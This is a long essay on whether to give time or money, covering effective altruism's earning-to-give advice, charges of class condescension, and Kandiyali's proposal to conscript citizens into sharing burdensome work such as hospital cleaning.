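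In one study, adding a single sentence closed two-thirds of the gap between giving time and giving money. One study can't measure the size of that effect very precisely, but it suggests that many people who prefer giving time would give money if they believed it worked. Toure-Tillery and Kassirer think people expect their time to do more good than their money because they see more of themselves in it.

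It is less clear whether the findings about praise have held up. *Which Matters More*, a study from September 2025, compared how much a helper's intentions and the outcome influence people's judgements. When participants judged other people, the two mattered about equally, with standardised effects of 0.31 to 0.32 for intention and 0.34 to 0.38 for outcome. When they judged themselves, outcome mattered much more. These results make it harder to claim that people largely ignore outcomes when they praise others, but they do not contradict Yudkin and colleagues, because intending to help is different from enjoying it.

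Other work supports the idea that people reward signs of feeling. PsyPost's *Anticipated emotions shape moral praise and character judgments of helpers* reports that participants in an experiment gave less praise to helpers who showed no emotion. Companies that donate their employees' time also seem more altruistic, especially if people previously thought them unfriendly, according to Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Corporate Giving*.

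### Comparing the explanations

The preference for giving time has at least four possible explanations. People may enjoy giving time more than giving money, use it as a sign of good character, overestimate how much it helps, or believe that serving someone in person is valuable in itself. The experiments suggest that each of the first three explains part of the preference.

Overestimating the help cannot explain the slider results, because the students could see that the charity would get 3 cents either way, or that their choice would lose it a cent. It cannot fully explain admiration either, since people praised Megan more even though they thought Kate had helped more. But it seems to explain much of how people choose to help when they have no figures in front of them.

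Wanting to show others good character explains the dating results better than it explains the slider results, because choosing time in the slider task won nobody any credit. The students might still have wanted to think well of themselves, which is hard to distinguish from enjoying giving. A feeling of control may also contribute. *Donating Time versus Money* argues that people feel they keep control of their time after giving it but lose control of their money. Letting donors choose how a charity uses their gift can increase gifts of money but has much less effect on gifts of time.

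None of these studies isolates a belief in the value of personal service. The students never met anyone they helped, so their preference cannot have depended on serving in person. To test for such a belief, researchers could ask volunteers to choose privately between cooking in a back room and serving the same number of meals at the tables. They would also need to separate the belief from enjoyment of company, perhaps by asking people to judge someone else's choice.

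### A bias or a missing value?

These experiments all study what people prefer and admire, and people can admire the wrong things. A utilitarian will regard much of that preference and admiration as bias. If donors give time because they wrongly think it does more good, charities should correct them, and judging by Kellogg Insight's figures, some of them will listen. Smith, Costello and Barasch (2023), in *Donate Your Work*, propose making gifts of money feel more like gifts of time, which could keep some of the pleasure of giving time without the inefficiency.

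A utilitarian could also make use of the preference for giving time. In the slider experiment, people who could give only money gave 30% as much as people who could give only time. If that held elsewhere, a charity would get more help by asking for time whenever an hour of volunteering was worth more than about 30% of the volunteer's hourly pay. The lawyer's cooking is worth about 27% of her hourly pay, so the kitchen would do about equally well with either request. This extrapolates far from a result about students and sliders, but it shows that a charity can have good reason to ask for the less efficient gift. The lawyer should still donate if she is willing to give up the hour either way. Yudkowsky's allowance for an hour of serving to keep up her motivation relies on much the same psychology.

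It also matters whether volunteers then give less money. Brown and colleagues cite some surveys finding that people who give more time also give more money, and at least one finding that people give one instead of the other.

A critic of the utilitarian calculation can reply that people make no factual mistake if they know money helps more and still admire the volunteer. They may see something that a count of meals leaves out, such as her caring enough to come. Johnson and Park connect their results with virtue ethics, the view that morality is mainly about having a good character, which includes feeling the right emotions. Even their more utilitarian participants did not favour the money donor. If anything, they were slightly more inclined to think that the volunteer cared more.

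Utilitarians can count the pleasure that guests get from the lawyer's company, so the critic must mean that her coming has value even if it makes nobody's life better. The experiments give this view only limited support. The students preferred to give time even when that meant dragging markers across a screen, which few people would see as an act of solidarity with the hungry. Praise for the donor of money also rose when Johnson and Park described her gift in hours, though she still met nobody. Much of the admiration seems to be for giving up time, which the lawyer also does when she works late.

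In the Nepal study, Kate's $1,350 paid carpenters who build houses for a living. Johnson and Park did not ask participants how much praise the carpenters deserved. They also did not ask any carpenters whether they would rather have Megan's help or Kate's money, though the answers might have been useful.

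## The charge of class condescension and the replies to it

Some people who will never earn much have described how the advice to earn and donate sounds to them. A trainee speech and language therapist wrote in Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism means Effective Inclusion* (2015) that people at effective altruism meetings nearly always asked early on, "Are you earning to give?" When the therapist said they expected to work in education or for Britain's National Health Service, many people responded warmly, but some suggested other careers, and some gave a "slightly patronising" reply along the lines of "how nice for you".

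The therapist thought earning to give was a great idea that most people could not put into practice. Retraining for finance or medicine would have meant a second degree, another loan, and subjects the therapist had never been good at. According to the post, the movement should encourage people to earn to give but celebrate small donors as well. One charity that treats parasitic worms had about 2,000 small donors. If each gives £10 a month, together they give £240,000 a year, enough to treat 480,000 people at about 50p each. (The post's figure of 720,000 does not follow from its other numbers.) A single donor on a therapist's salary can therefore pay to treat 240 people a year.

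Later complaints were more often about whom the movement recruits. Pinsent (2023), in *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, asked why the movement concentrated on elite universities, often paid above the market rate, and had offered $50,000 scholarships to high-school students when the money could have reached a broader group. An earlier survey, conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic, asked people in the movement what they disliked about it, and elitism was among the most common complaints from the 540 who answered.

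About 2,000 people answered a similar survey in 2024. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's 25 highest ranked. Their incomes are less certain, because the survey has not asked about income since 2020. Incomes reported in earlier surveys were surprisingly low, probably because so many respondents were students or had just started work. Only 15% said that earning to give was their main career strategy, up from 10% in 2022. Nobody knows how representative these respondents are. But the movement seems to be highly educated rather than uniformly rich, and most people in it would also have had to answer "no" to the therapist's question.

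People often call all of these complaints elitism or classism, which means treating people as inferior, or overlooking them, because of their social class or occupation. As objections to the advice to donate instead of serving, they contain at least four separate claims:

- it suits only people who are well paid
- it treats low earners as lesser people
- it assumes that someone poorer will do the work
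- it ignores what workers and recipients know

The usual defence is that comparative advantage ranks the ways a person could spend an hour, not people. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, adds that helping people indirectly is as legitimate as helping them in person, provided the job that pays for it is morally permissible. He thinks insisting on helping in person would be self-indulgent if the people you want to help would get less. On this view everyone's interests count equally, including those of people too poor to buy anything. The defence is good, but it works much better against some of the four claims than against others.

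### Advice for people who are not well paid

The therapist is right that few people can earn to give, but the same reasoning supports different advice for other people. On the earlier figures, an hour's pay buys more meals than an hour of cooking produces only if you earn more than about $27 an hour. If the therapist could get an extra hour of work at $22, the pay would buy 33 meals. An hour in the kitchen would produce 40 if the therapist cooks as fast as the lawyer, so a utilitarian should tell the therapist to cook.

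The reasoning can also support choosing low-status work as a career. Suppose infections are spreading in a hospital that has the money for two more cleaners but can't find anyone to take the jobs. Someone who could earn slightly more in an office and donate the difference would probably do more good by cleaning the wards. A person who would make an excellent nurse and a mediocre banker should consider nursing, especially somewhere short of nurses.

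So the claim fails as a criticism of the reasoning, though critics can fairly reply that the movement has seldom given this sort of advice. In Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism*, the socialist writer Nathan Robinson describes taking a careers quiz that 80,000 Hours used to offer, which recommended that he become a management consultant. When he changed his answers to say that he was bad at maths, science, writing and public speaking, it recommended the civil service, although someone with those weaknesses might have made a very good care worker.

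People in the movement have also called the pledge to give 10% of one's income classist. Giving that share may leave someone who earns $20,000 a year hungry, while someone who earns $1 million will only have to spend a little less on luxuries. The pledge made an exception for students, who could give 1%, but not for low-paid adults, many of whom were in a worse position to give.

A utilitarian should largely agree with this complaint. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If so, losing a tenth of your income lowers your well-being by the same amount whatever you earn, because ln(*y*) − ln(0.9*y*) is about 0.105 for every income *y*. But the millionaire's gift does fifty times as much good for the same sacrifice, so it makes sense to ask the millionaire for more. If losing a tenth hurts a poor person more than the logarithm implies, as it will if she has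 to skip meals, the case for a flat rate is even weaker.

Under Peter Singer's alternative pledge, people who earn less than $100,000 give 1% of their income, and those who earn more give a gradually higher percentage. This is fairer than a flat rate but much harder to remember. A simple slogan may well bring in more money, which is a respectable reason to keep the flat rate, but that doesn't justify thinking less of a cleaner who doesn't sign.

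### Respect for people who earn less

Robinson recalls hearing a graduate student tell a law student that she shouldn't become a public defender. Someone else would fill the post, he said, but if she became a corporate lawyer she could give most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity, which few corporate lawyers would do. By Robinson's account, the argument implied that taking the lower-paid job was close to murder. She became angry, and he took this as a sign that she couldn't cope with his logic.

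His logic wasn't especially good, because he assumed that her replacement would defend people as well as she would. 80,000 Hours apologised for this oversimplification in 2015. But even if his numbers had been right, they would show only that she could save more lives at the corporate firm, not that a public defender is a lesser person than a corporate lawyer. The calculation doesn't depend on Godwin's view that the archbishop was worth more than his chambermaid, and it gives the public defender's clients the same weight as the firm's.

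The graduate student could have learned from Chappell, who thinks one choice can be morally better than another without giving anyone standing to criticise people who choose the other. You deserve praise for doing something good that morality doesn't require, even if you could have done something better. On this view, someone could have told the law student about the malaria charity and then wished her luck as a public defender.

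This protects the dignity of people in low-paid jobs, but esteem is a harder problem. Chappell suggests that wealthy philanthropists may deserve more esteem than complacent people who do not want to donate more, and some philanthropists probably do. But suppose a cleaner who earns $25,000 and a lawyer who earns $250,000 each give a tenth of their income to the same charity. The lawyer's gift does ten times as much good, though the cleaner probably misses the money more. Anyone who esteems people in proportion to the good they do will nearly always esteem the rich more than the poor, even without prejudice against the poor.

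A utilitarian doesn't have to do this, because she can separate how much good a gift does from how much credit the giver deserves, and can give praise where it encourages people to do more. The therapist wanted something similar, asking the movement to highlight the achievements of anyone who had committed to giving, whatever the amount.

Other critics worry about how donors see the people they help. Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, cites the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, who observed that Singer and MacAskill, in their 2015 books, both ask readers to imagine rescuing people from a burning building, then tell them they could do as much good or more through effective altruism. Rubenstein thinks this teaches people in rich countries to see themselves as heroes. Mouser argues that it encourages donors to look down on people with pity, when they ought to feel compassion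 for them as equals.

Pearlman (2023), in *Solidarity Over Charity*, goes further and calls giving from rich to poor unavoidably "classist", because it implies that people at the bottom have nothing of value to offer those at the top. Pearlman prefers mutual aid, in which members of a community exchange money, goods and help as needed. In one example, working-class neighbours bring a truck and help a middle-class woman move house. This shows that they have something to offer her, but many people who worry about class would want her to pay them.

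A gift of money also doesn't have to imply that the recipient has nothing to offer. Guests at a soup kitchen are short of money, but they may be better parents or carpenters than the lawyer. Mutual aid also does little about inequality when rich people mostly know other rich people. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes this point about favouring one's own circle in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of essays against effective altruism. Pearlman accepts that money has to flow from rich to poor to some extent, and wants donors to recognise and offset the harm this can do to how they see the recipients. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give the lawyer a reason to keep her $100.

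### The people who do the work

The advice to donate assumes that someone poorer than the lawyer will cook. If the two earned the same, as the settlers on Gandhi's farm did, the lawyer would do better to do the cooking herself.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a broader complaint in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), which is that discussions of effective altruism hardly ever ask how its audience came to have excess wealth. She finds it plausible that people in rich countries owe their advantages partly to work they treat as free, including women's work in bearing and raising children and care work done by marginalised people around the world. Mouser quotes a blunter version from the writer Pete Mills: "professional philanthropy needs exploitation in order to mitigate the effects of exploitation".

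The lawyer's own home illustrates Crary's point. If the lawyer has small children, someone has to put them to bed while she works late, and that person deserves some of the credit for her donation. If she pays a babysitter $20 for the hour, she has $80 left to donate, which buys 120 meals instead of 150. If her husband or her mother does it for free, she can donate the full $100, but the calculation leaves out an hour of that person's work.

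But she would need the same babysitter if she went to the soup kitchen. Both options depend on the unpaid hour, so it isn't a reason to prefer serving to donating. Crary's argument is better as a criticism of donors who think they made their wealth entirely on their own, or who donate but oppose paid parental leave.

In reply to such criticisms, Chappell argues that you can try to make the economic system more equal and, until you succeed, encourage people with too much money to spend it well. He also responds to critics who say that effective altruism neglects political change. If their evidence shows that political change is the better bet, he argues, the principles of effective altruism already recommend it; otherwise, they have no grounds for calling it better.

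This is correct about the principles, but it doesn't show that anyone has looked for the evidence. Robinson points out that Singer's and MacAskill's books never mention Justice for Janitors or the Fight for 15, two American campaigns for better pay in cleaning and fast food. Suppose such a campaign could raise the pay of 1,000 cleaners, each working 2,000 hours a year, by $1 an hour. Together they would gain $2 million a year. If the lawyer's $100 raised the chance of success by only one in 10,000, it would be worth $200 a year to the cleaners as a group, on average, for as long as the rise lasted. These numbers are invented, and some of the money might come from other people who are not rich. But nobody can compare the campaign with a soup kitchen without some estimate of this kind, and a movement that says it wants to do the most good ought to have tried to make one.

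Robinson also argues that taxing bankers would be much more effective than persuading a few of them to donate. He may be right, and the lawyer can vote for higher taxes, but if she gives nothing until they pass, the kitchen will serve 150 fewer meals tonight.

### Whether you can pay someone else to care

Care ethics is a family of views that centre morality on sympathy, attention to particular people and responsibilities within relationships. Many of its supporters believe that caring for someone has value beyond its results. Pearlman compares this with friendship. If a friend valued your care only for what it got them, you would think them a poor friend. Pearlman argues that solidarity and community also have this kind of value, so volunteering locally may do good that a donation abroad would not replace.

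Pettigrew discusses Peter Singer's mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer spent a large amount on her care, and in 1999 he told an interviewer that this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Carol Adams, one of the editors of the collection, thinks Singer was right to pay and wrong to disown the decision, because he had a responsibility to a mother who had cared for him.

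Pettigrew replies that Singer had other responsibilities too. Nursing care in Britain costs about £800 a week on average, or roughly £200,000 over five years. By effective altruists' estimates, that sum would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Pettigrew allows that it may have been permissible to spend the money on better care, but he understands why Singer hesitated given these figures. Adams describes Singer as trying to take a view from nowhere. In Pettigrew's experience, people in the movement come closer to a "view from everywhere", because they feel about strangers' suffering much as others feel about their family's. This is only an impression, but it is at least as good as the impression that they are callous.

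Pettigrew also argues that you can give extra weight to people close to you and still conclude that you should help strangers far away, because you can do so much more good there. The same argument works for helping in person. Suppose the lawyer thinks that a meal she cooks herself is worth three times as much as one she pays for. Her 40 meals then count as 120, which is still fewer than the 150 she could pay for by donating. To break even, she would have to think each meal she cooks is worth 3.75 times as much, which is a lot to claim when other people would go without a meal as a result.

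Singer's mother is also a strange example to use in arguing that a hired substitute can't provide the value of caring, because the money presumably went to paid carers, and Adams regards paying them as a way for Singer to care for his mother. A better example would be a son who pays for an excellent nurse and never visits. A utilitarian can count the mother's disappointment, but a care ethicist will say that the son has failed her even if she is too confused to notice his absence. Most people would probably agree, and it is hard for a utilitarian to explain why they are right.

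The lawyer isn't in that position, because she doesn't yet have a relationship with the people at the soup kitchen. A cook who works there every day may know who has diabetes and who has just lost a flat. If what matters is that someone knows the guests, paying for more of the cook's time could help them more than an occasional visit from the lawyer, though it would be different if she came every week for years.

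Pearlman imagines you meeting a homeless man called John on a freezing day. You can spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or on treating eight children abroad for worms. Pearlman thinks it is morally good to buy the sandwich, and that taking out your phone and donating the $8 instead would be a slap in the face to John. Donating in front of him would be rude, but the children need the treatment just as much even though they can't see you buy the sandwich. Chappell can agree that buying it is good and that nobody should blame you for it. He and Pearlman disagree about whether treating the children would have been better.

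Pettigrew concedes to the care ethicists that a utilitarian can't promise to care for a relative whatever happens, because she might have to choose between keeping that promise and saving many children. Rich people face this choice all the time. Being unable to make the promise is a serious drawback of utilitarianism for families, but it matters much less to a person deciding how to help strangers.

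### What workers and recipients know

Pearlman describes learning one winter that police had raided the town's homeless camps and that people had lost the heaters they needed to survive in their tents. Local organisers raised the money for new heaters and propane tanks. A charity evaluator on another continent would have been very unlikely to find out in time.

Critics of effective altruism argue that it regularly overlooks this kind of knowledge. Mouser thinks donors should treat the people they want to help as experts on their own problems. Crary says the movement's insistence on judging everything from an abstract, neutral position looks like "a refusal to listen to demands for justice". The history of praise for dirty work gives the critics some support. Ambedkar, for example, knew how Gandhi's praise of scavenging would sound to people who had no choice but to do it.

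Pettigrew accepts part of this. Two contributors to the collection explain that campaigns for meat substitutes are unlikely to change what people eat in poor American neighbourhoods or outside the cities in Brazil, because the substitutes cost too much and the shops that sell them are too far away. People who live there already know this. Pettigrew also notes that effective altruists spend a great deal on finding out how to produce more years of healthy life, and much less on asking people what they want.

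He rejects the stronger claim that belonging to a community greatly reduces the need for other evidence. Society is complicated, and the people it harms can still be wrong about the causes. Mouser quotes the activist Dean Spade as saying that any poor person knows poverty comes from the greed of bosses, landlords and health insurers, among other things, but plenty of poor people would disagree. The cook may know exactly what his kitchen lacks without knowing any better than the lawyer why rents are rising.

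The movement has also recommended at least one charity that leaves decisions to recipients. GiveDirectly gives money to very poor families in Africa without conditions, and GiveWell championed it for many years. Mouser approves of this, but objects that donors and recipients never meet and so can't build a political movement together. But the families might also want a say in whether they meet the donors, and some would presumably want only the money.

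A utilitarian should listen when it will help her do more good. Chappell says that any kind of evidence can count, and that relying only on randomised trials would be a mistake. So the lawyer should ask the cook and the guests what the kitchen needs before she gives it anything. If they say it has enough cooks but throws away food because the freezer is broken, an hour's pay towards a new freezer may provide more meals than cooking or hiring a cook would.

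This reply doesn't satisfy critics who think she owes people a hearing even if she learns nothing from it. Suppose she already knows about the freezer from the kitchen's accounts. A utilitarian can recommend a meeting if the guests would otherwise resent her, or if she might be wrong. If neither is true, a utilitarian would consider the meeting a wasted hour. Mouser would say that the way we give aid shows people whether we regard them as equals, and that this is part of the good we should try to do. Many charities that consult their clients presumably believe something similar, but utilitarians who care only about well-being can't fully agree.

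Crary's objection is more radical. She thinks we can recognise what matters morally only by being sensitive to particular circumstances, so it makes no sense to measure the "most good" from outside them. Her view still leaves room for benevolence, because the right response to some circumstances is to aim at other people's well-being. A line of hungry people outside a kitchen seems to call for this response. If so, even Crary could prefer 150 meals to 40, although she would not conclude that every moral question has the same form.

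### The advice and the people who give it

Many of these complaints are about the manners and habits of effective altruists. Chappell sets them aside as sociology, which he thinks is of limited philosophical interest. He says that what matters to someone deciding how to live is whether some version of the project is worth pursuing, and that nobody has to imitate the people who already pursue it. This is a fair way to assess an idea, since saying "how nice for you" to a speech therapist does not refute comparative advantage.

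The debate about elitism shows how easily people confuse the idea with the habits. In 2022 some people in the movement defended recruiting from top universities, partly because their graduates tend to have the financial security to take unstable jobs. That is an equally good reason to offer secure jobs. A manager at one research organisation, which had screened up to 10,000 applicants, replied that a degree from Harvard or Oxford didn't seem to predict who did well, though a colleague was surprised by this and the organisation had not analysed the data.

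A year later the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told Pinsent that he had taught effective altruism to about 80 students at an American state university. He thought only three to five of them would be competitive for research jobs in the movement or good at explaining its ideas to the public, and he attributed this mainly to intelligence. He had judged their intelligence largely from class discussions and essays, and Pinsent suggested he might be confusing it with an aptitude for the movement's ideas. Miller accepted that this was a legitimate concern. He also said the movement underestimates how many very bright people are outside elite universities.

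Even if Miller was right, he was describing who would be good at certain research and outreach jobs. You don't need to be good at philosophy to donate £10 a month or scrub a pot. Joel Tan, a colleague of Pinsent's, pointed out that many of the most able people in the world live in poorer countries and never get the education that would bring them to a recruiter's attention. He also thought a movement without popular support would struggle to gain political power. Another reader, David Nash, replied to Pinsent that the movement exists to benefit the poorest people, animals and future beings, and should choose whatever strategy helps them most. In January 2026 someone asked in the thread why the movement doesn't recruit its beneficiaries as well.

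The habits of effective altruists matter to a utilitarian because they have consequences. Someone who gives £10 a month for forty years gives £4,800, slightly more than the roughly £4,000 it takes to save a life in Pettigrew's figures. If a patronising remark persuades one such person not to give, one more person may die. Chappell similarly calculates that if the critics talk one person out of earning to give who would have donated an extra $50,000 a year, about ten more people will die each year. Both calculations could be right, and both are reasons to be careful when talking to people about their jobs.

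The therapist planned to stay involved and pledge part of a modest salary. Others who were told "how nice for you" may have given up, and they would not have written a post about it.

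## Proposals to share or compensate burdensome work since 2020

In spring 2020, governments drew up lists of essential workers who should keep going to work during the Covid-19 pandemic. The lists included doctors and nurses, but also cleaners, refuse collectors and supermarket cashiers. In *The Covid-19 Care Penalty*, the economist Nancy Folbre (2020) noted that social need defined this group while markets had set its members' pay, and she asked why social need and pay so often diverge.

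Sabrina Hopps was one of these workers. She cleaned patients' rooms at an acute care facility in Washington, DC, repeating the same routine of scrubbing, sanitising and mopping about twelve times a day. Some of the patients were in intensive care, and she said she could be cleaning the room of someone with the virus without knowing it. She told an interviewer that housekeeping "has never been respected". She earned $14.60 an hour, above the median for her sector, and shared a small apartment with her daughter, her granddaughter and a son who had had cancer.

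The philosopher Jan Kandiyali begins *Sharing Burdensome Work* with a woman's story. He argues that the state should require every citizen to do some burdensome work.

### What is unjust about the housekeeper's job

Kandiyali defines burdensome work as work that centrally serves basic human needs, meaning things a person must have for a minimally decent life, and that imposes considerable burdens on whoever does it. Hospital cleaning is an example. A doorman in a luxury building may be bored all day, but his work isn't burdensome in this sense, because the residents could open the door themselves.

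Burdensome work can injure people, as in mining or deep-sea fishing, or damage their mental health, which researchers have linked to slaughterhouse work. Repetitive jobs can also stunt people's abilities. Kandiyali cites research from 1983 in which workers who had long done such jobs showed less intellectual flexibility and motivation, much as Adam Smith had feared. Low status is also a burden, because people whom others look down on may come to share that low opinion of themselves.

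Kandiyali thinks the harm of gruelling work is bad luck in a very poor society where everyone has to do it to survive. It becomes an injustice when it falls on only some people and the society could avoid this. Hopps values her job because patients depend on it, but it may still be unjust. Kandiyali imagines a father who takes the bedtime cuddles and leaves the nappies and bottles to his partner. Even if she finds the nappies worthwhile, he isn't doing his share.

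On this account Hopps suffers four injustices:

- **Pay.** The median wage in low-paid American health jobs was $13.48 an hour in 2019, while for doctors it was $105.
- **Burdens.** She does the dirty and dangerous work, and her colleagues do most of the interesting work.
- **Appreciation.** Other people overlook how necessary her work is, or how hard.
- **Status.** They don't treat her as an equal, whatever her work contributes.

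Appreciation here is a kind of esteem, while the complaint about status concerns her dignity. In a 2012 American survey, housekeeping ranked last in prestige among 44 hospital occupations.

### A civic service

Before Kandiyali, the philosopher Paul Gomberg argued in *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007) that a society should share out its routine labour, because otherwise some people will spend their lives on it and never develop their abilities. Gomberg called this concern contributive justice. Michael Sandel brought the term to a much wider audience in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), arguing that people need the chance to win esteem by producing what others need, as well as a fair share of goods to consume. Sandel suggested moving taxes from wages to consumption, wealth and financial transactions, and did not propose conscripting anyone.

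Kandiyali models his proposal on military service. The state would draft citizens to clean hospitals and schools, pick fruit, collect refuse or help look after frail old people. It would train them first and excuse those unable to work. He leaves open whether they should serve in one stretch on reaching adulthood or for about two weeks a year until retirement, whether they could choose the job from a list, and who would pay them. People could still choose to do burdensome work full time.

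He warns that sharing could hurt Hopps if a government did nothing else. Many conscripts would compete with her for work, so her wages might fall or she might lose her job. He would therefore add generous unconditional payments for people out of work, a guaranteed living wage, and free lifelong education and training.

With these in place, Kandiyali expects sharing to reduce all four injustices. People who had cleaned wards might press politicians and companies to pay cleaners properly. Doctors would work fewer hours as doctors, so hospitals would need more of them, and some former housekeepers could train for better work, such as giving inoculations or taking X-rays, examples he borrows from Gomberg. Former conscripts would know how hard cleaning is and might tie their rubbish bags properly. A snob who spent weeks working beside Hopps might discover that the job takes more resilience than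 he thought, or that she has talents and ambitions of her own. Even if the snob learned nothing, cleaning would no longer be something only poor people do.

A short period of service might change what people know about cleaning, but it would do little to spread the burden. If a fifth of all work is burdensome and people work 46 weeks a year, everyone would have to do about nine weeks of it a year to share it equally. If the service lasted two weeks a year, the four-fifths of workers with other jobs would cover only about a sixth of the burdensome work, and full-time workers like Hopps would still do the rest.

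Sharing burdensome work might also do less for status than Kandiyali hopes, because Ambedkar's objection to the Brahman in Gandhi's ashram also applies to a surgeon who takes a turn mopping floors. Kandiyali admits that his claims about attitudes are speculative.

Kandiyali doubts that machines will make the question obsolete, because somebody has to clean and repair them, and because people who need care want it from another human being.

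### Refuse collectors after the applause

The pandemic was a partial test of whether people respect burdensome work more once they notice how much they need it. Slutskaya, Game and colleagues (2025), in *Status Fixity and Dirty Workers' Experiences of Recognition*, interviewed 42 refuse collectors, street cleaners and grounds workers in London and south-east England. The interviews took place between the first two lockdowns in 2020 and again after the second ended in 2021. All the workers were men who had worked for their councils for five to forty years.

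The pandemic had made the job harder. People cleared out their garages, ordered more online and ate pizza in the parks. One street cleaner thought the litter had almost trebled within two weeks. Some crews were short of staff and worked six days a week.

During lockdown, people stuck at home could see who emptied their bins, and they clapped and wrote thank-you cards. One litter picker blushed and wondered whether to wave back like a celebrity. Another worker said he was "quite choked up" when a woman asked where everyone would be without them. The men were pleased, though many refused to be called heroes for doing a job they were paid to do.

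Most workers did not expect the recognition to last. "People have got short memories", one said. A dustcart driver said that the public had gone from clapping to treating his crew "like dirt again", and that residents had left threatening notes in the bins. Those who dealt directly with the public tended to feel the recognition and the later disappointment more strongly. Pay had not improved either. One man's rent took nearly all his wages, and another kept telling his daughters that they would go on holiday next year.

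Slutskaya and colleagues conclude that the workers came to see their low status as fixed. The interviews are good evidence of how the men felt in 2020 and 2021, but weaker evidence of public attitudes, which the researchers did not measure. Some of the men were predicting that the respect would fade rather than reporting that it had. The study includes no women and does not cover the period after 2021.

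Kandiyali could reply that clapping from a doorstep is nothing like sharing the work. The public learned that refuse collection was necessary, but not what the job was like. Several of the men thought the pandemic had pushed people further apart, because some could stay safely at home and others had no choice. Sharing the work would at least have both groups collecting refuse together. Still, weeks of seeing how much they depended on refuse collectors changed people's behaviour only briefly, so it is optimistic to expect two weeks of collecting refuse to change it for life.

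### The freedom objection

The most obvious objection is that the state would force people to work. Kandiyali replies that the service would take up a small part of a working life, that people could plan for it, and that no favoured group would be exempt. Outside the service, people could take any job they liked. He contrasts this with forcing people into whatever career makes them most productive, which would control their whole working lives. Many states already require jury duty or military service, and some send new doctors and teachers to places that are short of them. He admits that most of these duties are less restrictive than his proposal.

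Kandiyali also thinks critics exaggerate how free people are now. No law stops Hopps from becoming a radiographer, but she has rent to pay and no money for training. If sharing burdensome work gave people like her a wider choice of jobs, the state would be limiting the freedom of the best off to increase that of the worst off. He argues that liberals who follow John Rawls should take this seriously, because Rawls wanted institutions to make liberty worth as much as possible to the least advantaged.

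Most of Hopps's new freedom would come from the living wage, the unconditional payments and the free training, which a government could introduce without conscripting anyone. The service itself would add some vacancies for people who had retrained. It would probably also help the well-off understand why the other measures are needed, which may be the best argument for it. But the scheme would be safe only if voters already supported those measures, and in that case they would have less to learn from the service.

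### The efficiency objection

Specialising is efficient partly because people improve with practice. Someone who packs groceries all year gets faster at it than a conscript. Kandiyali replies that only burdensome work would be shared, and that most of it is fairly easy to learn, so the loss would be small. He may be underestimating the work, since he also expects conscripts to find that cleaning is harder than it looks. But even if conscripts were as good as Hopps from the first morning, a larger loss would remain, because skilled people would be away from their own jobs. Kandiyali agrees that this problem of comparative advantage is a major concern.

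If Britain has 300 doctors per 100,000 people and each spends two of 46 working weeks cleaning, patients lose the work of 13 doctors per 100,000 people, and hospitals gain the work of 13 full-time cleaners. Gregory Lewis estimates, after controlling for wealth and other factors, that one doctor prevents the loss of about 2.5 years of healthy life each year. At that rate, 13 doctors would prevent the loss of about 33 healthy years annually, roughly equivalent to saving one life. Across Britain, that would be about 700 lives a year, although Lewis's data could not rule out an effect of zero.

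The first of Kandiyali's three replies is that long hours bring diminishing returns. A philosopher who has written for seven hours may lose almost nothing by spending the eighth on housework. Kandiyali cites a study of 2,500 workers in Iceland who cut their week from 40 hours to 35 without becoming less productive. But those workers had the extra time off, whereas under his proposal doctors would spend it on chores such as laundry, which some people find restful but a doctor at the end of a long shift might not.

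He also says that hospitals should hire more doctors to make up for the lost time, which would take about 14 more per 100,000 people. He sees this as an advantage, since more people would get to be doctors. This seems right in the long run if plenty of capable people can't get into medical school now. In the meantime, hospitals would be short of doctors, and training the new ones would use money that could have raised cleaners' pay.

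Kandiyali's last reply is that efficiency is only one value among several. People could have fewer goods, but still enough, and be better off overall if they respected one another more. A utilitarian can accept this, and would disagree with him mostly about facts, such as how much respect the service would create and what people would have to give up for it.

A utilitarian would also compare the service with a tax. Suppose the service pays $14.60 an hour. A doctor who normally earns $105 an hour and serves for 80 hours earns $1,168 instead of $8,400, a loss of $7,232. If she keeps seeing patients and pays $7,232 in extra tax instead, her income is the same as if she had served. Her patients keep two weeks of her time, the hospital can pay somebody else $1,168 to do the cleaning, and the state has $7,232, enough to raise one full-time cleaner's pay by about $3.60 an hour.

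Rousseau preferred labour service to taxes because he feared that people who only paid would stop caring. Kandiyali's case is similar. The tax would leave Hopps with far more money, but the doctor wouldn't learn what cleaning a ward is like. She might learn most of it from a few days of compulsory cleaning during medical training, at a much lower cost.

### Ted and Anne

The last objection Kandiyali considers is about whether the state should forbid people from paying others to do their share of burdensome work. Ted hates the work and has cheap tastes. Anne minds it less and would like a higher income. Ted offers to pay her to do his share, and she accepts. Both prefer this to each doing their own share.

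Kandiyali thinks the preferences would often be tainted. Ted may be an aristocrat who thinks toil is beneath him, and Anne may have grown up believing she is fit only for drudgery. Satisfying such preferences would entrench the inequality that produced them. This is a fair worry, but an official could hardly tell whether someone like Anne had been taught to think little of herself or simply wanted the money. It is also risky to overrule a woman's choice on the ground that other people have given her a low opinion of herself.

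Kandiyali would forbid the trade even if both preferences were innocent. If many people made similar deals, the Teds would have time for complex activities that win esteem, while the Annes would get little credit for cleaning. People might come to see the Annes as inferior, and the Annes might start to believe it. He compares the ban to the way the state treats free healthcare. Some people would happily give up their right to it for cash, but the state does not let them because it considers healthcare too important.

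This argument can work even if every Anne is a good judge of her own interests. Suppose Ted would pay up to $3,000 to avoid his two weeks and Anne would do them for $1,500. If they agree on $2,000, he gains $1,000 and she gains $500. Now suppose 10,000 pairs do the same, and each deal slightly lowers the standing of people who do this work, by an amount that each Anne would pay 20 cents to avoid. Anne loses only 20 cents' worth of status from her own deal, so she makes it. But she loses $2,000 worth from all 10,000 deals. She ends up $1,500 worse off than if nobody had traded, which is more than the $1,000 each Ted gains. A ban would then benefit the Annes, and the two groups taken together.

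If the harm is 2 cents instead of 20, each Anne loses $200 worth of status through the deals but is still $300 better off, and a ban makes everybody worse off. No one has measured this harm. It may well be small in Kandiyali's society, because Anne would have a living wage and free training, and could refuse offers she found insulting. Ted would probably have to pay her well, and good pay tends to raise a job's standing, as it apparently did for San Francisco's garbage collectors.

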